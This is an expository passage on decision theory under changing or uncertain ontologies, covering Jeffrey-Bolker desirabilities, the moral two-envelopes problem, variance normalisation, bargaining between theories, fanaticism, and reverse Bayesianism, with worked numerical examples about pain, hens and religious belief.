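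The mathematics for this comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. In their theory, a person gives both a probability and a desirability to propositions such as "it will rain" or "I will visit my sister". There needn't be any complete descriptions of the world underneath. The main requirement is that desirabilities average properly. If $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, then

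$$U(X\text{ or }Y)=\frac{P(X)\,U(X)+P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}.$$

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) contrasts Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, in which people only have to evaluate propositions they think could be true, with Leonard Savage's better-known theory. Savage's theory requires a person to rank even absurd options, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

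Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. The theory also allows some values that a program couldn't calculate from a complete history of the world. Suppose that pressing a button at least once is worth 10 points and never pressing it is worth −10. However many days pass without a press, no program can determine from the record that the button will never be pressed. But someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance they will eventually press it can give their situation a desirability of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

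A reviewer of Demski's post agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem for utility functions, but thinks that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would need to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their desirability as it learns. The reviewer thinks another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, though it has its own drawbacks.

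A simple case supports the reviewer's doubt. Suppose a woman gives "my husband is in pain" a desirability of −10. She then learns that pain can be either of two kinds of nerve activity, A and B, and that A accounts for 80 per cent of cases. She doesn't have to discard her old judgement, which is an advantage over a utility function that returns an error. But she now needs desirabilities for A and B, and the averaging rule only requires that

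$$0.8\,U(A)+0.2\,U(B)=-10.$$

She could assign −10 to both kinds, following Yudkowsky's default. She could also assign −12 to A and −2 to B, or even −15 to A and +10 to B, in which case she would be glad whenever her husband had B. All three are consistent with her old judgement, so if a drug turns A into B, the theory doesn't determine whether she should want him to take it.

The theory would not help a former believer who had been certain that souls existed. They would have considered every proposition about a world without souls impossible, so under the theory they wouldn't have needed to evaluate any.

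## Choosing when it is uncertain which ontology is true

A person can translate a value into a new ontology and still doubt that the new ontology is right. Physicists disagree about whether Everett's branches exist, and nobody knows exactly which states of which brains are painful. The natural proposal is to translate the value into each ontology that might be true, work out how good an option would be in each one, and weight each result by the probability that its ontology is true.

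Let $O_1,\dots,O_n$ be the candidate ontologies and $p_i$ the probability that $O_i$ is true. The value of an option $a$ is then

$$V(a)=\sum_{i} p_i \sum_{s\in S_i} P(s\mid a,O_i)\,u_i(s).$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of possible states in $O_i$, $P(s\mid a,O_i)$ is the chance that $a$ leads to state $s$ if $O_i$ is true, and $u_i$ is the person's utility function translated into $O_i$. The inner sum is the option's expected utility within one ontology, and the outer sum averages these across ontologies.

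### One scale or several

Suppose a woman scores a comfortable day for her husband as 0 and a day of backache as −10. A new drug would make him drowsy, which would lower the day's score by 3 points. She is 60 per cent confident in a theory of pain on which the drug removes his pain, and 40 per cent confident in one on which it only stops him from showing it. With the drug, the expected score of his day is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × (−13) = −7. Without it, the score is −10, so she should want him to take it.

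The calculation works because all the numbers come from one utility function. If each translation maps the new states back to the old ones, as de Blanc's does, then −10 means "as bad as a day of backache" on both theories. Changing the unit of the old function multiplies every number by the same amount, so the decision stays the same.

But suppose she has no way back to the old states and has built a separate utility function for each theory. She can multiply the second function by 10 without changing any preference it represents. The drug now scores 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × (−130) = −53.8, and doing without it scores 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−100) = −46, so she should want him to refuse it. Multiplying one function by 10 affects her choice exactly as if she had multiplied the odds of that theory by 10. Moving a function's zero point doesn't affect her choice, because it adds the same amount to every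 option's score. The formula therefore gives no definite answer until she decides how large the two functions' units are relative to each other.

A believer who now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that souls exist could easily be in this position. They may have one utility function that scores saved and lost souls, and another that they made up later for a world without souls.

### The two-envelopes problem

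The choice of unit can change a decision without anyone noticing. Suppose a woman thinks a hen's broken leg is equally likely to matter as much as a person's or a hundredth as much. If she gives the person's injury a value of 1, the hen's has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. If she gives the hen's injury a value of 1, the person's has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5, so the hen's injury matters about 0.02 times as much as the person's. If she can spare either one person or ten hens from a broken leg, she should spare the hens by the first calculation and the person by the second.

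Brian Tomasik describes a similar case, with one human and two elephants, in Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. The name comes from an older puzzle in which someone picks at random between two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. Whatever amount $x$ they hold, the other envelope seems equally likely to contain $2x$ or $x/2$, which averages $1.25x$, so they should apparently swap, and then, by the same argument, swap back.

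Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains the mistake with actual sums. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping either gains $10 or loses $10, for an average gain of zero. The argument for swapping goes wrong because it treats $x$ as a fixed unit, when $x$ is $10 if the person gains and $20 if they lose.

The second calculation about the hen has the same fault if the woman is unsure only about what hens feel. It sets the value of the person's injury at 1 if hens feel as much as people do and at 100 if they feel much less. This implies that the person's leg would hurt a hundred times more in the second case, though only the hens' feelings differ.

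### Anchoring the unit in one's own experience

Shiller therefore recommends keeping the human value fixed and letting the animal's vary, an approach that grew out of discussions with Michael St. Jules and others. We know how bad a pricked finger feels by pricking one, and learning how neurons produce the feeling wouldn't make it hurt more or less. Shiller points out that learning how much chickens suffer shouldn't make a person's migraine any better or worse either. Not existing is set at 0 and human welfare at 1 on every theory, which fixes the scale. On this approach, the hen is worth 0.505.

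Anchoring ties every translation to the original scale. The woman cared about pain before she had any theory of it, and the theories are attempts to find out what she was caring about and who else has it. Her own pain can therefore serve as a common unit even if she doesn't know which theory is true, but the hen's pain can't, because the woman understands it only by comparison with her own.

The remedy needs a fixed unit, though, and a person may be unsure how their own experiences compare. Suppose someone thinks a disappointed ambition is equally likely to matter half as much as a week of toothache or twice as much. On average, the disappointment counts as 1.25 toothaches if they use the toothache as the unit, but the toothache counts as 1.25 disappointments if they use the disappointment. They have experienced both, so direct knowledge doesn't favour either unit.

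Beings with different experiences would also anchor their units differently. Imagine aliens whose suffering is equally likely to be half as bad as ours or twice as bad. We would count their suffering as 1.25 times ours, and by the same reasoning they would count ours as 1.25 times theirs. Each side would help the other first, although both would have done better to agree in advance to look after their own. This looks like the swapping of envelopes again. One reply is that the two sides have different evidence, since neither has felt what the other feels, and that people with different evidence often have to bargain to avoid waste. The disagreement can then be reasonable, but someone who wants to be impartial between humans and aliens may still doubt that their own pain should be the unit.

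The problem is deeper when the ontologies disagree about what the anchor is. Some philosophers think pain has a felt quality that no physical description captures. Others, called illusionists, think the brain only represents its states as having such a quality. Someone who cares about pain, whatever it turns out to be, can give it the same value on both views, much as Yudkowsky advises. But someone who cares about the felt quality itself would say that what they care about doesn't exist if the illusionists are right. They can't use a toothache as the unit, because its value for them differs between the two views.

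### Uncertainty about facts or about values

Tomasik argues that whether the problem of choosing under uncertainty can be solved depends on what the person is uncertain about. Suppose someone measures pleasure by the number of neurons firing each second in certain parts of the brain. If they know the figure for humans but not for elephants, they have one utility function and are missing a fact, so they can calculate the expected value of making elephants happy. But suppose they know all about both brains and can't decide whether to count each animal equally or in proportion to its neurons. Then they are choosing between two utility functions, and Tomasik shows that multiplying one of them by 1,000 reverses the decision. An anti-realist can also have this second kind of uncertainty, about which function they would adopt after learning and thinking more.

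By this test, uncertainty about ontology usually contains both kinds. Whether Everett's branches exist and what the drug does to the husband's nerves are questions of fact. How to translate a value into an ontology can be a question of value, even when the person knows that the ontology is true. So the probabilities $p_i$ represent ignorance about the world, but doubt about which $u_i$ to use may be doubt about values.

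Everett's theory provides an example of the second kind. Suppose a world splits into 1,000 branches overnight, and a person can do 2 points of good today or 1 point in every branch tomorrow. If each branch counts for a thousandth of the original world, tomorrow's good is worth 1. If each branch counts as much as the original, it is worth 1,000. In Tomasik's calculation, someone who gives these views equal probability and fixes the value of today's world should wait, because waiting is worth 500.5 on average and acting today is worth 2. If they fix the value of a branch instead, today's good is worth 2,000 on the first view and 2 on the second, an average of 1,001. Waiting is worth 1,000 on both views, so they should act today.

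No experiment could settle how much a branch counts. Counting each branch as much as the world the person already knows gives a hardly sensible answer, because with enough further splitting, almost everything that mattered would happen in the universe's last moments. Treating a branch's weight as its chance avoids this, since splitting then doesn't change the total.

Even when the uncertainty is about values, someone's reason for changing their mind can sometimes determine how to compare the old and new values on one scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Sophie, who used to think that her family mattered more than strangers and now suspects that everyone matters equally. Her new view could mean that strangers matter as much as she thought her family did, or that her family matters only as much as she thought strangers did. If she was moved by the thought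 that it is arbitrary who her relatives are, the first version fits better. If she was moved by the simplicity of a theory without special relationships, the second does. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, similarly argues that we should compare moral theories by their content, including the claims that justify their values, and not just by the numbers they assign.

This approach suits changes of ontology well, since the person usually knows what discovery prompted the change. If someone learns that hens have more of the nerves involved in pain than people had thought, they have a reason to raise the value they place on a hen but no reason to lower the value they place on a human. The approach helps less when the person knows of no such discovery, as with the two ways of counting branches.

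### Giving each view equal influence

Even if nothing in two theories' content makes them comparable, a person could adopt a rule for putting them on one scale. Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues show that this gives too much influence to theories that sort everything into two categories. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent confidence in the view that all lies are absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. Lockhart's rule treats a lie on the first view as being as bad as that outcome on the second. Under this rule, she shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the absolute ban falls to one in a hundred million.

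MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread. For each theory, the person subtracts the average score of the options from each option's score, then divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The person then averages each option's adjusted scores across the theories, weighted by how probable each theory is. MacAskill and colleagues offer this as a fair way to decide when theories have no common scale, and they don't claim it shows how the theories really compare.

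The woman with the hens can apply this method when choosing between doing nothing, sparing one person and sparing some number of hens. With ten hens, the options score 0, 1 and 10 if hens matter as much as people, and 0, 1 and 0.1 if they matter a hundredth as much. The two sets of scores have the same proportions with the person and the hens swapped, so after rescaling she is indifferent between sparing the person and sparing the hens. She should spare the hens if there are eleven or more. If she had instead given a person the same value under both views, two hens would have been enough to outweigh the person, and if she had given a hen the same value under both, it would have taken 51.

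However, the result depends on which options she counts. If doing nothing is impossible, each theory has only two scores, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between them the same size on both theories. She should then be indifferent between sparing the person and sparing the hens, whether there are ten hens or ninety. The number of hens matters only if she counts the option of doing nothing, which she would never take. MacAskill and colleagues know that adding or removing options can change the verdict. Measuring the variance over every conceivable option would avoid this, but nobody could do the calculation, so they tentatively prefer to use the options at hand.

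Splitting an option in two can also change the variance. Doing nothing while sitting and doing nothing while standing shouldn't together count for twice as much as doing nothing. MacAskill and colleagues propose assigning each option a size and dividing that size when the option is split. This solves the problem if people can agree on the sizes.

More worryingly, Johan Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that, over several choices, methods like this can leave someone worse off by the standards of every theory they take seriously. Suppose a woman gives three theories equal probability and must accept or reject three proposals. Each proposal is worth +1 on two of the theories and −3 on the third, and a different theory assigns the −3 each time. Equalising the variance within each choice makes every theory's gap the same size, so the majority wins and she accepts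 all three. The total on every theory is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so rejecting all three would have been better. Using the same scale for all three choices would have prevented this, but she could only have such a scale if she had already decided how the theories compare.

### Bargaining between views

Another approach imagines that each theory has a representative and that the representatives negotiate. Tomasik prefers a version of this, in which factions of an imaginary parliament divide a person's charitable resources between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea exact with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. The person chooses the option that maximises

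$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a)-d_i\big)^{p_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the value, on theory $i$, of what would happen if the negotiations failed. Multiplying any one utility function by a constant multiplies the whole product by a constant, so the choice stays the same. The representatives never need a common unit.

Suppose the woman has £100 to divide between a hospital and a hen sanctuary. One theory values only money that goes to the hospital, and the other only money that goes to the sanctuary. If failure means getting nothing, the formula tells her to divide the money in proportion to her probabilities, which is £50 each at even odds and £90 to £10 at nine to one. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that some philanthropists already do something like this, and they defend a bargaining approach partly because it can support such a split.

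Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find several faults with bargaining. The answer depends on what would happen if the talks broke down, but nothing determines that, because nobody really negotiates. The answer also depends on whether the person considers one decision at a time or many together, because representatives can trade concessions across issues. The formula makes the woman indifferent between splitting the £100 equally and tossing a coin to decide who gets it all, which few people who like splitting would accept. In a draft, they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to some version of maximising expected value. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call this an open question.

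Bargaining is harder to justify when the uncertainty is about facts. If the woman cares equally about pain wherever it occurs and is only unsure whether hens feel any, one of the two theories is false, and money spent to satisfy the false theory's representative may do no good. She should give each pound where she expects it to prevent the most pain. If further donations to the sanctuary do as much good as the first, that probably means giving everything to one place.

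### Ontologies with much more at stake

Even with a common scale, an unlikely ontology can determine the whole choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but knows that about $10^{19}$ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person. If she thinks there is a one in 100 million chance that their suffering matters as much as ours, the expected importance of insects is still about 12 times that of all humans. She could therefore end up spending her life on a project that she thinks is almost certainly worthless. The wager on moral realism relies on the same kind of multiplication.

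Values that put one thing above everything else make the problem worse. The woman who refused £5 million to work on a Sunday put avoiding God's displeasure first. Dai noted that she could lose her faith and still go on obeying, because someone who reasons by the laws of probability can't give God's existence a probability of zero.

No evidence can raise a probability of zero, because learning multiplies the probability by some factor and zero times anything is zero. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point about absolute moral rules, arguing that even someone who thinks such rules are false should be able to change their mind if God announced that they were true. So suppose the woman now thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that God exists. Working on Sunday then has a one-in-a-million chance of displeasing God and staying at home has none, so she still turns down the £5 million.

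Her money would hardly ever influence her choices. The commenter who raised such cases under Dai's 2012 post cited a proof that people with these preferences behave almost exactly as if they had no lower priorities, because two options almost never tie on the highest one. If taking a different road to work changed her chance of meeting a persuasive priest by one in a billion, she would have to choose her route on that basis.

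Giving God's displeasure a value of minus infinity would be no better. If she also gave a tiny chance to a god who is offended by rest on Sundays, both working and resting would have an expected value of minus infinity, and the formula couldn't compare them. Ranking the options by God's displeasure first lets her compare the two gods' probabilities, but then her other concerns matter only when the options tie on that ranking.

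She has another way out, depending on how she translates her values into a world without God. Her old preferences put money and family on a lower level than obedience, but they rested on the assumption that there was a God to obey. She might decide that in a godless world, her children's welfare would belong on the top level. Suppose disobeying God counts as −1 on that level, and what £5 million would do for her children if there is no God counts as 0.001. At odds of a million to one against God, the money contributes about 0.001 and the disobedience about −0.000001, so she should work. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar choice of scale for absolute moral rules and suggest dividing one's confidence between the two scales. In their example, a person should tell a life-saving lie if they give the scale more favourable to lying at least 1/99 of the probability they give the absolute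 rule.

This way out works only if her old values didn't already cover worlds without God. If she had always thought that family would matter less than obedience even if there were no one to obey, ranking family higher now would change her values rather than translate them.

A person could also limit how much anything can matter. If no outcome can score above 1,000 or below −1,000, an ontology with a probability of one in a million can change an option's value by at most 0.002. But someone who thinks the world is already close to the upper limit will barely care about saving another million lives. And, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report, Beckstead argues that anyone who avoids being dominated by small probabilities must sometimes refuse a tiny extra risk for an arbitrarily large gain. Bargaining doesn't fully solve the problem either, since an unlikely theory can still determine the choice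 if the likelier one would lose far more from a failure to agree.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The formula adds up results only for ontologies the person has thought of. A physician in 1300 couldn't have given bacteria a probability, however small, because the idea wasn't available. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory called "reverse Bayesianism" of how people should respond when they discover such a possibility.

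Suppose the physician blames a fever on an imbalance of humours with probability 0.6, on bad air with 0.3 and on poison with 0.1. Someone then suggests bacteria, which the physician gives a probability of 0.5. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old possibilities must keep their relative probabilities, so they fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. This reverses ordinary learning, in which a person rules something out and scales the rest up. If the physician later ruled out bacteria, the probabilities would return to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

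Their theory imposes a similar requirement on preferences. A person who becomes aware of new outcomes should rank gambles among the old outcomes as before. The person can therefore keep the old utility function, though its unit and zero point may change, and only has to extend it to the new outcomes.

The woman whose dog has a limp can do this easily. She gave recovery a utility of 1, the limp 0.8 and death 0. Then the vet mentions that the leg could be amputated, which she had never considered. She keeps her three numbers and asks what chance of recovery, with death otherwise, she would find as good as having a healthy dog with three legs. If she says 90 per cent, the new outcome has a utility of 0.9.

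The requirement helps much less in an ontological crisis. It preserves the values of old outcomes that are still possible, but the believer who scored futures only by souls has no such outcomes left and needs a new value for every outcome.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality even for beliefs. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after saying they had to work late. You suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. The possibility that they are simply good friends now seems more likely, relative to an affair, than it did before. The new possibility affects how you should compare the old ones, so their relative probabilities should change.

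New possibilities can change old preferences in a similar way. When the dog's owner hears about amputation, she may look up three-legged dogs and see how happily they run. She may then realise that she had exaggerated how much a perfect walk matters to a dog, and raise her rating of the limp from 0.8 to 0.9. This change violates Karni and Vierø's requirement, but she seems to have a good reason for it. The requirement is more reasonable as a default, which people should follow unless considering a new possibility teaches them something about the old ones.

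Anna Mahtani objects in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) that the rule can conflict with itself. Suppose you are about to toss a fair coin and believe that all such coins have a lion on the tails side. You give heads, tails and "lands showing a lion" a probability of 0.5 each, since the last two seem to be the same event. Then you learn that a few coins show Stonehenge instead. If heads and tails keep their relative probabilities, both stay at 0.5, and the lion must fall below 0.5. If heads and the lion keep theirs, heads and tails can no longer be equal. The coin is still fair, but the rule doesn't specify which pair's relative probabilities to preserve. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results.

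One old value can split into several in the same way. The landowner's preference for preserving mass became two preferences when relativity distinguished two quantities he had called "mass". Telling his trustees to keep his old preference doesn't help, because they still need to know which quantity he cared about.

A person can also prepare for possibilities they can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2017) allow for people who expect to discover new outcomes, and who give those unknown outcomes a utility that reflects how hopeful or afraid they are. The dog's owner might assign a 5 per cent chance to the discovery of a treatment she can't now imagine. If she expects that treatment to be equally available whether she chooses physiotherapy or painkillers, the 5 per cent chance adds the same amount to both and doesn't affect her choice between them. It does count against putting the dog down,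 because a dead dog can't benefit from any treatment.
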